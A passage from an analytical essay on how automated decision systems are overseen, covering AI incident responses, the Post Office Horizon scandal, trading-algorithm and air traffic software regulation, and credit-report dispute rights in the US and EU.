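Nobody has run a study like these on automated decisions. The nearest evidence comes from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws heavily on news reports. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025. Since 2023 the database's editors have tagged reports that record a response, originally defined as a public statement from whoever developed or used the system. Only 48 incidents had such a tag, and the share was 5.8% among incidents added since the tagging began.

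Even that share is a generous estimate. Richards and colleagues judged that only five of the 163 tagged reports on the 48 incidents were official statements that the responsible organisation had volunteered. The others recorded what victims, campaigners or legislators did, or quoted a spokesperson whom a journalist had contacted. In the official statements, organisations promised to learn from the incident but did not explain what they had learned or would change.

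Incidents with an identifiable culprit were no more likely to get a response. The same organisation had both developed and used the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. Neither the developer nor the user was known in 9.4% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with a response. Most of these involved deepfakes, which are fake images, audio or video made with AI. In one, students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of female classmates. Although no one had recovered the images, parents organised, the police investigated, one victim and her mother lobbied in Washington, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill.

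Richards and colleagues suggest that having no one to hold responsible helped to mobilise people. The way the editors applied the tag probably exaggerates the pattern, because when nobody can issue an official statement, they can only tag other people's reactions, and a demand for action then counts as a response.

Legal powers seem to have mattered more than embarrassment. In seven of the incidents that drew a response, a company's system had harmed its own users. Authorities held the company to account in three of these, sometimes under existing trade or data protection law. Most of the other four ended with a statement or a temporarily disabled feature. Government systems, which include most of the back-office software in the database, drew only one response, even though some had led to wrongful arrests. In that case, Detroit police tightened their rules on facial recognition after three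 false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

These numbers can't show how much coverage helps, because nearly every incident in the database had already been in the news, so there is no comparison group of failures that received no coverage. Richards and colleagues also warn that the sample favours surprising or controversial events reported in English, and that a handful of editors submitted many of the reports. A missing tag does not prove that nothing happened, since a regulator may have acted later without anyone updating the entry. The database does show that AI failures often make the news without a recorded correction.

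### The Post Office Horizon case

The UK's Post Office scandal was public for years before the government fully dealt with it. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of the branches, had to cover any shortfall that Horizon showed. Many of the shortfalls did not exist. More than 900 people were convicted of theft, false accounting or similar offences in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. The decisions were partly automated, since Horizon reported the supposed losses and people chose to prosecute.

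The subpostmasters easily noticed the harm, since the Post Office was demanding their money, but they struggled to identify the cause. Many who rang the helpline heard that nobody else was having problems, so they could not tell a software fault from their own mistake or a dishonest assistant. The demands were also hard to challenge in court, because English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence.

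The trade magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in Wales, helped form a campaign group that year, and members of Parliament took up the matter. Under this pressure, the Post Office hired forensic accountants, who reported defects in Horizon in 2013. The Post Office later ended their contract. It still defended the system after a decade of press coverage, organised campaigning and political support for the victims.

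Bates and 554 others sued, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and a public inquiry was soon under way. But most of those convicted still had to appeal one by one, and many were too old, ill or distrustful of the courts to try. By the start of 2024, the courts had overturned only 93 convictions.

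ITV broadcast the drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* from 1 to 4 January 2024. On 10 January the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a law to clear the subpostmasters as a group. Parliament passed it in May, quashing most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Parliament does not normally overturn court verdicts, and ministers accepted that the law would also clear some guilty people.

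The timing makes it very likely that the drama was at least part of the cause. The court ruling had not led to a mass exoneration in four years, but the government promised one within a week of the last episode. Dozens of possible new victims also contacted lawyers after the broadcast, which suggests that it helped people recognise their own experience.

But in December 2023, before the drama aired, the government's own advisory board on compensation had recommended that all the convictions be overturned. The inquiry had been hearing damaging evidence for almost two years, ministers had already offered £600,000 to each person whose conviction had been quashed, and a general election was due within about a year. Some form of faster exoneration might well have come in 2024 without the drama. Most plausibly, the drama brought the decision forward and made it broader. By then the facts were no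 longer in dispute and a remedy had already been proposed. In Eisensee and Strömberg's terms, this was a marginal case, where coverage can make the most difference. Had the drama aired in 2012, the Post Office would still have been insisting that Horizon was sound, and no judgment would have contradicted it.

The attention also focused more on the people Horizon had harmed than on the conditions that let the harm continue. The 2024 Act cleared the subpostmasters but kept the presumption that computers work properly, so it did not help later defendants who had to challenge a program's figures in court.

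## Why are trading algorithms and air traffic tools supervised with little public attention?

The Horizon scandal dragged on for years until the public took an interest, but trading algorithms and air traffic tools seem to be overseen without much public attention. Regulators write detailed rules for them and collect data about them, although few people outside finance and aviation think about them. They are the strongest counterexamples to the claim that oversight needs public attention, but how much they count against it depends on how well the oversight works and whether earlier bursts of attention created it.

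### The controls on trading software

Two agencies write most of the American rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the stock market. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are contracts to trade something later at a price agreed now.

The SEC's market access rule applies at the point where an order enters the market. Some brokers used to let customers send orders through the brokers' direct connections to the exchanges without any checks, a practice known as "naked" access. The SEC's *Rule 15c3-5*, a guide for small firms, explains that the rule effectively ended this. A broker's software must now check orders before they go out and block any that look like mistakes or would take the customer or the broker over a preset financial limit. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year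 that they comply with the rule.

Circuit breakers pause trading after a sharp price move. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US stock trading normally stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. These breakers paused the market four times in March 2020. A second kind keeps each share's trading within a band around its average price over the last five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes, so people have time to check whether the price is a mistake.

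Regulation SCI (for "systems compliance and integrity") covers exchanges, clearing houses and other organisations that run the market's main systems. They must test those systems, review them every year, keep backups and tell the SEC promptly about serious failures. The regulation does not cover most brokers.

The consolidated audit trail is a database that records every order in US shares and options, from when a customer places it until it is filled or cancelled. Regulators use it to work out afterwards who did what, but it doesn't block orders. Previously, they had to collect records from each exchange and broker and match them up.

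In the EU, MiFID II has required firms since January 2018 to test a trading algorithm away from the live market before using it. They must also have a kill switch that cancels all their unfilled orders at once. Staff must monitor trading as it happens, with automatic alerts within five seconds of a problem.

Under nearly all of these rules, firms check their own software and the regulator checks, or can check, the firms. This works only if the firms check their software properly or the regulator notices when they don't.

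### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices were already falling that day when, at 2.32 pm, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500. Its algorithm aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. The algorithm ignored price and time, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

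High-frequency traders, whose software can buy and sell within a fraction of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them again, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) identifies this loop as the core of the official explanation. A simplified model shows when such a loop gets out of control. Suppose other business produces a volume of $B$ contracts each minute, and each contract the fund sells changes hands $k$ times within the minute, counting the first sale. Total volume $V$ then follows

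$$V_{t+1} = B + 0.09\,k\,V_t$$

If $k$ is 5, volume settles at about 1.8 times $B$. If $k$ is 12, then $0.09k$ is more than 1, and volume keeps growing until the fund runs out of contracts or something interrupts the trading. The regulators' final report found that in one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The fund finished its sale in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken it more than five hours.

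The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, to about 9% below the previous close, and some shares briefly traded for a cent. The futures exchange's own software then stopped the fall by pausing E-Mini trading for five seconds, before any regulator or reporter could have acted. Buyers returned, and prices recovered most of the loss within about 20 minutes.

The cause remained in dispute. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, objected that the sale made up only 1.3% of that day's E-Mini volume, and less than 9% of the volume while it was happening. CME had an interest in defending its market, but the figures make it hard to blame the fund alone. *The Flash Crash* cites a survey from June 2010 in which over 80% of US retail advisers named overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading as the main contributors. The same study used records that identified each trader's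 orders, and concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash and had traded much as they did on the three previous days. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, whose fake orders had added to the selling pressure that day. The regulators' report had not mentioned him. Even overseers with excellent data missed a contributor to the crash, though they understood more of it than people who relied on the news.

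### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces its failure to a software function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg split a large order into smaller ones and used a counter to determine when the large order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

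In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to market. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. When trading opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it.

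In 45 minutes, Knight Capital's software turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million. The loss took it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

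Knight did not compare the orders entering the router with those leaving it, a simple check that would have caught the error. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop new orders. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but staff didn't generally read such messages.

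The market access rule already required controls against this kind of error. The SEC found that Knight had been breaking the rule since it took effect in July 2011, more than a year before the loss. Its chief executive's certification for 2012 was also defective. No regulator noticed these failures in time, so the case is evidence against quiet supervision as well as for it. The SEC later established exactly what had gone wrong and fined Knight $12 million in October 2013, in what SEC (2013) describes as its first enforcement action under the rule. The loss was much larger than the fine and gave other brokers a far better reason to check their own software.

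A more recent error suggests that such controls have improved but still let some erroneous trades through. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. An algorithm began selling the rest and had sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. UK regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024.

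### Did visible events produce the trading rules?

If public attention drives oversight, the rules should follow the crashes and stall when interest fades. The dates fit that pattern only in part.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1988 | US exchanges adopt market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987 |
| January 2010 | SEC proposes the market access rule |
| 6 May 2010 | Flash crash |
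| 26 May 2010 | SEC proposes the consolidated audit trail |
| 10 June 2010 | SEC approves trading pauses for individual shares |
| 3 November 2010 | SEC adopts the market access rule |
| July 2012 | SEC adopts the audit trail rule |
| 1 August 2012 | Knight Capital loses over $460 million |
| March 2013 | SEC proposes Regulation SCI |
| September 2013 | CFTC asks for comments on controls for automated trading |
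| November 2014 | SEC adopts Regulation SCI |
| December 2015 | CFTC proposes Regulation AT |
| January 2018 | MiFID II takes effect in the EU |
| June 2020 | CFTC votes to withdraw Regulation AT |
| 2024 | The audit trail is fully in operation |
| June 2025 | SEC drops a proposal to extend Regulation SCI to large brokers |
| 2026 | ESMA issues guidance on supervising trading algorithms |

The trading pauses for individual shares are the clearest case of an event producing a rule. The CFTC and SEC published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) within 12 days of the flash crash. Two days later, senators held the hearing recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Examining the Causes and Implications of the May 6, 2010, Market Plunge* (2010). The SEC approved the pauses five weeks after the crash.

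The market access rule doesn't fit this explanation. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) proposed the rule more than three months before the crash. The rule would not have prevented the crash, since the fund was placing a genuine order that it could afford. The crash may still have hastened the rule's adoption in November. The SEC also drafted the rule amid some public attention, because high-frequency trading had been in the news since the summer of 2009 and several senators had complained about it.

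The audit trail was only partly a response to the flash crash. The SEC proposed it 20 days after the crash, so staff must have started work on it earlier. But the crash showed why regulators needed it, since they took almost five months to reconstruct one afternoon's trading. The database then took 14 years to complete. Public interest in the crash can't have lasted that long, so a permanent agency must have kept the project going.

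Regulation SCI followed failures at Knight and several exchanges, but it replaced a voluntary SEC programme that dated from 1989. In both cases, the events seem to have prompted regulators to finish or strengthen work they had already begun.

A proposed rule can fail when attention fades before it is final, as Regulation AT did. The CFTC unanimously proposed it in December 2015. It would have required many automated trading firms to register, set detailed requirements for their risk controls and let the agency demand their source code without a subpoena. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) records 54 comment letters on the first version, many of them hostile, and 19 more after a public meeting, all of which expressed concern. The agency softened the proposal in 2016, did little with it for more than three years, then withdrew it by three votes to two.

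In place of Reg AT, the CFTC proposed three general principles for exchanges, which it adopted in December 2020. *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020), from the FIA, the futures industry's trade association, says the new proposal drew on extensive discussions with FIA members. Rostin Behnam, one of the commissioners who voted against the withdrawal, pointed out that three sentences of principles were replacing more than six pages of rules. This outcome is close to what Culpepper's theory of business power would predict for a subject that few voters follow.

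The withdrawal has other possible explanations. The power to take source code without a subpoena troubled even some people who favoured regulation, and the 2016 presidential election changed who ran the CFTC. Commissioner Brian Quintenz argued that exchanges and trading firms had already adopted most of the necessary controls out of self-interest. Behnam replied with an example from autumn 2019, when message traffic in one futures market rose tenfold. The exchange tightened its rules afterwards, but Behnam thought that a CFTC rule could have prevented the surge. The withdrawal did not remove the older controls. This case suggests that a regulator can keep existing rules in place without public attention, but may struggle to add new ones that the industry opposes.

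### How aviation checks its systems

In the UK, NATS controls most en-route air traffic and the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) regulates it. The CAA approves NATS's safety management system, the procedures NATS uses to assess the risks of its own equipment. NATS must tell the CAA before it makes a significant change, and the CAA decides whether to audit that change. According to figures in the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), NATS notified the CAA of 309 changes from 2019 to 2023, and the CAA audited 96 of them, or 31%. The CAA routinely inspects a sample of changes and relies on NATS's own checks for the rest.

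The EU has moved towards certifying the equipment itself. Under rules from 2023, its aviation safety agency, EASA, must certify the systems that controllers use to keep aircraft apart or talk to pilots. Manufacturers of less critical equipment can mostly declare that it complies.

Incident reporting reveals problems that inspectors don't see and passengers would probably never know about, such as two aircraft coming too close. In the UK and the EU, pilots, controllers and engineers must report certain safety incidents within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. The law protects people from punishment when they report honest mistakes. In the US, NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976, so that people can describe their errors without giving their names to the regulator.

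International rules also require countries to investigate accidents independently of the aviation regulator, to prevent further accidents rather than to assign blame. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch do this work, and both can criticise the regulator.

Collecting reports does little good if nobody analyses them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found over 15,000 occasions since October 2021 on which helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport had come within a nautical mile of each other, with less than 400 feet of vertical separation. In 85 of these cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart laterally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already had the data but restricted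 the helicopter route only after the crash.

### The UK failure of 28 August 2023

NATS uses a program called FPRSA-R to extract the UK part of each flight plan and pass it to controllers. At 8.32 am on a bank holiday Monday, the program received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, had added waypoints (named positions that mark a route) to the plan.

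The program correctly identified where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and then searched for the exit point. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The program accepted it because the original plan contained DVL, but there the code referred to Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The aircraft now appeared to leave the UK long before it arrived. As designed, the program shut itself down to avoid sending false data to controllers. The backup took over, ran the same software on the same plan and shut down too. The sequence took about 20 seconds.

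Staff could enter about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, whereas the program normally handled 700 to 800 at busy times, so NATS had to limit the number of flights. Restarting the program didn't help, because the faulty plan was still first in the queue and stopped it again each time. An engineer who could perform a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. NATS did not contact the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, for more than four hours. The company's engineers then found the solution within about 30 minutes.

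The failure disrupted travel for over 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million, but caused no reported safety incidents. The CAA review found that NATS had specified how the program should treat duplicate waypoints. The manufacturer left that logic out of the code, and neither company's tests revealed the omission. Both companies said nobody could reasonably have foreseen such a rare combination of circumstances, since the program had processed 15 million flight plans without encountering it. The review panel still thought the system should have been able to set aside one bad plan and process the others.

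The CAA had not audited any of the program's upgrades. It chose audits mainly on safety grounds, and a failure of this program seemed more likely to delay passengers than to endanger them. That judgement proved correct, but it meant nobody outside NATS was checking for the kind of failure that happened. The CAA team responsible for NATS had also shrunk from three engineering inspectors to two after 2018, the year the program entered service.

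NATS installed a permanent fix on the night of 18 September, three weeks after the failure and before the CAA had appointed its panel. The CAA published the inquiry's final report, with 34 recommendations, in November 2024. According to the CAA's *Addendum* (2026), all 34 were either complete or "embedded" in continuing work by June 2026.

The CAA's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL's August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025) uses "embedded" to describe several measures that are still undecided. These include stronger financial incentives for NATS, on which the CAA will not decide until 2028, and a proposed statutory body to represent air passengers, which the government was still considering. In December 2025 the CAA was having trouble recruiting specialists, and expected to start checking systems for resilience in early 2026 if it could fill its vacancies. However, when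 NATS had another failure in July 2025, the CAA judged that the response prevented a repeat of the 2023 disruption.

Heavy news coverage of stranded passengers in 2023 probably helped bring about an independent review, but NATS had strong reasons to correct the software anyway. Most of the slowest reforms are meant to protect passengers.

### AI tools for air traffic managers

In September 2026 the FAA introduced SMART, an AI tool for the traffic managers who plan the flow of flights across the country. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the tool combines about 200 data streams to predict congestion and disruption from bad weather. Controllers still give pilots their instructions. The launch was part of an $875 million effort to make US airspace more efficient. Critics quoted in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose,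 2026) said the effort would not solve the bigger problems in air traffic control. By 11 November SMART was in use nationwide, according to *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* (Broderick, 2026).

The FAA both runs US air traffic control and regulates its safety, so it approves its own tools. A separate office within the agency oversees the air traffic service, and Congress and government auditors can investigate, but no outside body has to agree before a tool goes into use. The UK has separated these roles, and NATS would have to notify the CAA of a similar tool there. In Europe, EASA proposed its first detailed guidance on trustworthy AI in aviation in November 2025. Since 2025, the FAA has also used machine learning to search incident reports for dangerous patterns, which might help address the neglect that the Washington collision exposed.

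SMART, an AI air traffic control tool, attracted more public interest than air traffic software usually does. The FAA has used programs to schedule arrivals since the 1990s with little comment, but SMART arrived when many people were anxious about AI, as Rose (2026) noted in *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* In the same report, the head of the company building SMART explained how it works. Don Beyer, a congressman from the Washington area, was sceptical about introducing it at local airports. Graham (2026) reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that a conversation with the head of the FAA eased some of his worries. Public attention therefore led to an explanation within weeks. However, a reassuring conversation is a much weaker check than an audit, and the FAA extended the tool to the whole country less than two months after launching it.

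### What trading and air traffic control have in common

Both fields have a permanent regulator with a legal right to detailed data. The SEC could work out which of Knight Capital's eight servers had failed and what the company had changed in 2005. Regulators can also fine the organisations they supervise or restrict what they do, so a request for records is hard to ignore.

The harm is also easy to trace, because an unwanted trade has a time, a price and a buyer, and a grounded flight has a flight plan. Nearly everyone who suffers a serious loss will notice it, and most can find out which system caused it, which are two of the four steps a complaint must pass through.

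Finally, those harmed by failures include organisations that know how to complain. Brokers, investment funds and airlines employ lawyers and engineers and deal with their regulators all the time. Airlines bore about £65 million of the cost of the 2023 failure and pressed NATS and the CAA for changes.

The share of the loss that falls on the organisation running the software also matters. Knight paid for almost all of its own mistake. NATS expected a penalty of about £1.8 million, roughly 2% of the total cost of the 2023 failure, and the review panel thought NATS's incentives to prevent disruption were too weak. An organisation in NATS's position therefore relies more on its regulator for a reason to improve its software than a company in Knight's position, which has good reason to do so even without inspections.

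Because both fields share all these features, comparing them cannot show which feature matters most. The 2023 failure offers a clue, since the same regulator oversaw the same program for two kinds of harm. It gave close attention to safety, which has legal priority and which airlines, crews and passengers all agree on. It gave less attention to delays, for which passengers bear many of the costs and have little organised support. Passengers could not claim the fixed compensation that airlines normally owe for long delays, because the failure counted as an extraordinary circumstance. The airlines also declined to help the review panel contact passengers for a survey.

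Organised parties may also use their influence to weaken oversight, as the trading industry did with Regulation AT. They help the public most when the same failures would hurt them too. Big investors will demand action if an algorithm crashes the market, because they lose money, but an algorithm that costs each of a million savers a few pence a year might never prompt a complaint.

### Did past disasters build this oversight?

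Trading algorithms and air traffic tools may be supervised with little public attention today because earlier public attention led to the creation of their regulators. Congress set up the SEC in 1934, after the 1929 stock market crash and widely reported Senate hearings on the conduct of bankers. It created the FAA's predecessor agency in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people. NASA's aviation safety reporting system followed a 1974 crash near Washington.

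This is largely right as history, but incomplete. In 1935 a group of US airlines set up the country's first air traffic control centre themselves, at Newark, because they stood to lose if their aircraft collided. The federal government took it over the following year.

If attention in 1934 or 1958 can still support inspections today, oversight does not need continued public attention. Both agencies fit Downs's view that institutions often outlast the concern that created them.

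But regulators can weaken in quiet times. The CAA lost an inspector, the CFTC dropped its rule, and the FAA did not act on years of close calls near Washington. In the two aviation cases, a later failure exposed the gap in oversight. Occasional public attention probably helps maintain oversight as well as establish it, even if daily attention isn't necessary.

The history is less encouraging for back-office software in other fields, because the disasters that led to the SEC and the FAA were sudden and conspicuous. A benefits program can do comparable damage over several years, one letter at a time, without any single event that would lead a legislature to create a regulator.

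## What do notices and dispute rights achieve in credit scoring?

Credit scoring also harms people one at a time, but US law dictates much of what a lender's refusal letter must contain. Although most people have only a vague idea of how scores work, anyone a lender refuses learns of the refusal, gets reasons and can challenge the records behind it. Americans have had these rights for about half a century, so credit scoring is a good test of whether a system stays accurate when the people it affects can see its decisions.

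### How a score settles a loan application

Banks, card issuers and debt collectors send account details to credit bureaus, usually every month. The three largest US bureaus are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Their software matches each record to a person using information such as name, address and Social Security number. A bad match can put one person's debt in another person's file.

When someone applies for a loan, the lender orders their credit report and a score. A company such as FICO has built the scoring formula by comparing past borrowers' credit records with whether they later repaid. FICO says payment history makes up about 35% of its standard score and amounts owed about 30%.

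On many scoring scales, a fixed number of points doubles the odds that a borrower will repay. Suppose that at a score of 600, 30 borrowers repay for each one who doesn't, and that every 20 points doubles those odds. Then

$$\text{score} = 600 + 20\,\log_2\left(\frac{\text{odds}}{30}\right)$$

A borrower with 120 to 1 odds of repaying scores 640. If a debt that isn't hers lowers her score to 600, she looks four times as risky as she is. The lender's software combines the score with her income and existing debts. A lender that requires at least 620 would turn her down, and a less strict one might accept her but charge more interest.

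### The 1970 law

Credit bureaus became a public issue in the 1960s, before general-purpose scores existed. Retail Credit, later renamed Equifax, held files on tens of millions of Americans. Its investigators asked neighbours about people's drinking, marriages and reputations, and most people had no way to find out what their files contained. Books and articles about privacy raised concern, as did the bureaus' plans to put their files on computers. Congress held hearings in 1968, Senator William Proxmire introduced a bill in 1969, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act became law in October 1970.

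The industry still won concessions. The Act shielded bureaus from most defamation suits. People could learn the "nature and substance" of their files but had no right to a copy. Congress also relied on individuals to find errors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could take bureaus to court but had no power to inspect them routinely. Routine inspection became possible only in 2012, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, began supervising the larger bureaus.

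### One refused applicant

The applicant with the false debt can use rights from two laws, both of which Congress has strengthened since it passed them.

| Step | What the law requires | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The lender must give its main reasons, or tell her how to request them, normally within 30 days | Equal Credit Opportunity Act 1974, as amended in 1976 |
| Notice about the report | The lender must name the bureau, disclose the score it used and explain her rights | Fair Credit Reporting Act 1970, as amended |
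| Free report | The bureau must supply her report free if she asks within 60 days | Fair Credit Reporting Act |
| Dispute and correction | The bureau must investigate, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it cannot verify | Fair Credit Reporting Act |

Lenders usually combine the first two steps in one adverse action notice. They have to give her a specific reason, such as an unpaid debt in collection, and can't just say that her score was too low. She orders her credit report, finds a debt she doesn't recognise and disputes it. The bureau passes the dispute to the debt collector that supplied the record. If the collector confirms the debt, the bureau will probably keep it on her report. If the bureau deletes the debt, she still has to apply for the loan again, because the lender has no duty to reopen its decision.

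The notice therefore lets the applicant connect the refusal to a particular set of records and find out where to complain. Complaints about other back-office systems often fail at these two steps. The notice doesn't ensure that anyone will take her complaint seriously.

### How many reports are wrong

The best evidence on errors is an old study that the FTC sent to Congress in December 2012. The FTC recruited 1,001 people whose ages, backgrounds and credit scores matched those of the general public. Trained assistants reviewed 2,968 credit reports with them, about three per person, and encouraged them to dispute any error that might affect their credit. Researchers then obtained new reports and compared them with the originals.

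Mithal, an FTC official, reported the results to a Senate subcommittee in 2013. Of the 1,001 participants, 262 disputed something, and 206 of them got at least one report changed. The changes altered the scores of 129 people, or 13% of all participants. The corrections moved about 5% of participants into a lower risk category, so the errors had probably made borrowing more expensive for them. About 5% of the roughly 200 million Americans with credit files would be about 10 million people.

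The study treated any change as proof of an error. This may overstate how common errors are, since bureaus must delete even true records they can't verify. It may also understate how common they are, because bureaus can wrongly reject a dispute and people have little reason to dispute an error in their favour. The FTC later went back to participants whose disputes had not fully succeeded, and reported in 2015 that nearly 70% still thought at least one item was wrong.

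Dispute rights worked fairly well for people who had a trained assistant's help using them. But these errors were still in the files 42 years after the Act, probably because most people had never checked them. No government study has repeated the exercise on this scale. In a 2024 Consumer Reports project, 44% of participants found an error, but they were volunteers, and people who suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer.

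### Complaints and dispute outcomes since then

Complaint counts can't replace a new study of how accurate credit reports are. In 2025 the CFPB received 5.8 million complaints about credit and consumer reporting, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). That is more than 37 times as many as in 2019, and errors can't have multiplied that fast. The CFPB attributes much of the growth to credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge bad records, and to social media advice and AI agents that file complaints. The total also counts complaints rather than people, and one person can complain about up to four companies in a single session.

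The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, estimates in *What States Can Do Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026) that tens of millions of people also dispute records directly with the bureaus each year. The bureaus don't publish the outcomes. Outsiders can examine recent outcomes only for complaints sent through the CFPB, which forwards each one to the company and records the response.

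ProPublica (2026) analysed those records and found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025, while Equifax's showed no similar fall.

The falls at Experian and TransUnion coincided with deep cuts to the CFPB's supervision. Days before the change of president in January 2025, Equifax agreed to pay $15 million and reform its dispute process under a binding order. The CFPB approved a similar action against TransUnion but never brought it. After the CFPB criticised the bureaus in a 2022 report, the rate at which they gave consumers relief rose to about ten times its 2020 level.

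Experian and TransUnion blame the change on illegitimate complaints from credit repair firms. That could explain part of it, but Equifax faced the same kind of complaints. The comparison covers only three companies, and the Equifax order did not mention complaints sent through the CFPB. Pressure from a regulator still explains the change better than the notices do, since applicants' legal rights had not changed.

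Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, used the dispute process without success. Her report listed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband, and her score fell by about 85 points. She disputed the loan twice with the bureaus and then complained through the CFPB. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt. In December 2025 she sent another dispute by certified mail, with a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she did not owe the money. TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the request came from her.

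ProPublica also reports that in 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers to handle disputes covering 38 million items. If those workers had checked every item, they would have had about half a minute for each. Software handles much of this work, so an applicant who disputes an automated decision often receives a second automated decision. NCLC (2026) argues that the bureaus' automated process falls short of the "reasonable investigation" that the Act requires. According to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), the CFPB has acknowledged that the bureaus' software rejects batches of complaints that share common phrases. A person who asks a chatbot to write her letter could therefore have a genuine complaint rejected because it resembles other people's.

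Consumers and two of the three credit bureaus disagree about how often people contact the bureau before complaining to the CFPB. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), around 90% of people who complained about the bureaus said they had tried to resolve the problem with the bureau first. Equifax confirmed this for about 37% of complaints and TransUnion for about 30%, while Experian's figure was as high as the consumers'. The disagreement matters more now because the CFPB tells people to go to the bureau first and warns that it may ignore their complaints if they don't.

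### Two European rulings

A US notice gives reasons for a refusal but does not show how the score was calculated. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice on the GDPR's rules for automated decisions go further.

The first case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret, and argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had nobody to ask, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

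A scorer in SCHUFA's position must therefore give people meaningful information about the logic of the score. It also needs a legal ground for the scoring, such as explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards. A lender that decides without meaningful human involvement must give the same kind of information about its own decision. The ruling makes it harder for organisations to escape the GDPR's rules by having a clerk approve the software's output, but a lender can still argue that its staff gave real weight to other evidence.

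The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet later supplied information suggesting that the customer's credit was good, which made the refusal harder to understand. In February 2025 the Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used the data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but a scorer could explain how far different data would have changed the outcome.

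Companies can still try to protect trade secrets, but they must give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. This could matter more than the explanation the customer receives, because the regulator or court can test whether that explanation is true. Credit scoring is also a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, which has its own timetable.

### Bias across applicants

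Even a complete explanation covers only one person's case. Suppose a scoring formula ignores rent payments. A woman who has paid rent on time for 20 years but never borrowed may receive a truthful notice that her credit history is too short. She has no error to dispute, and she can't tell from the notice whether the formula disadvantages one ethnic group more than another.

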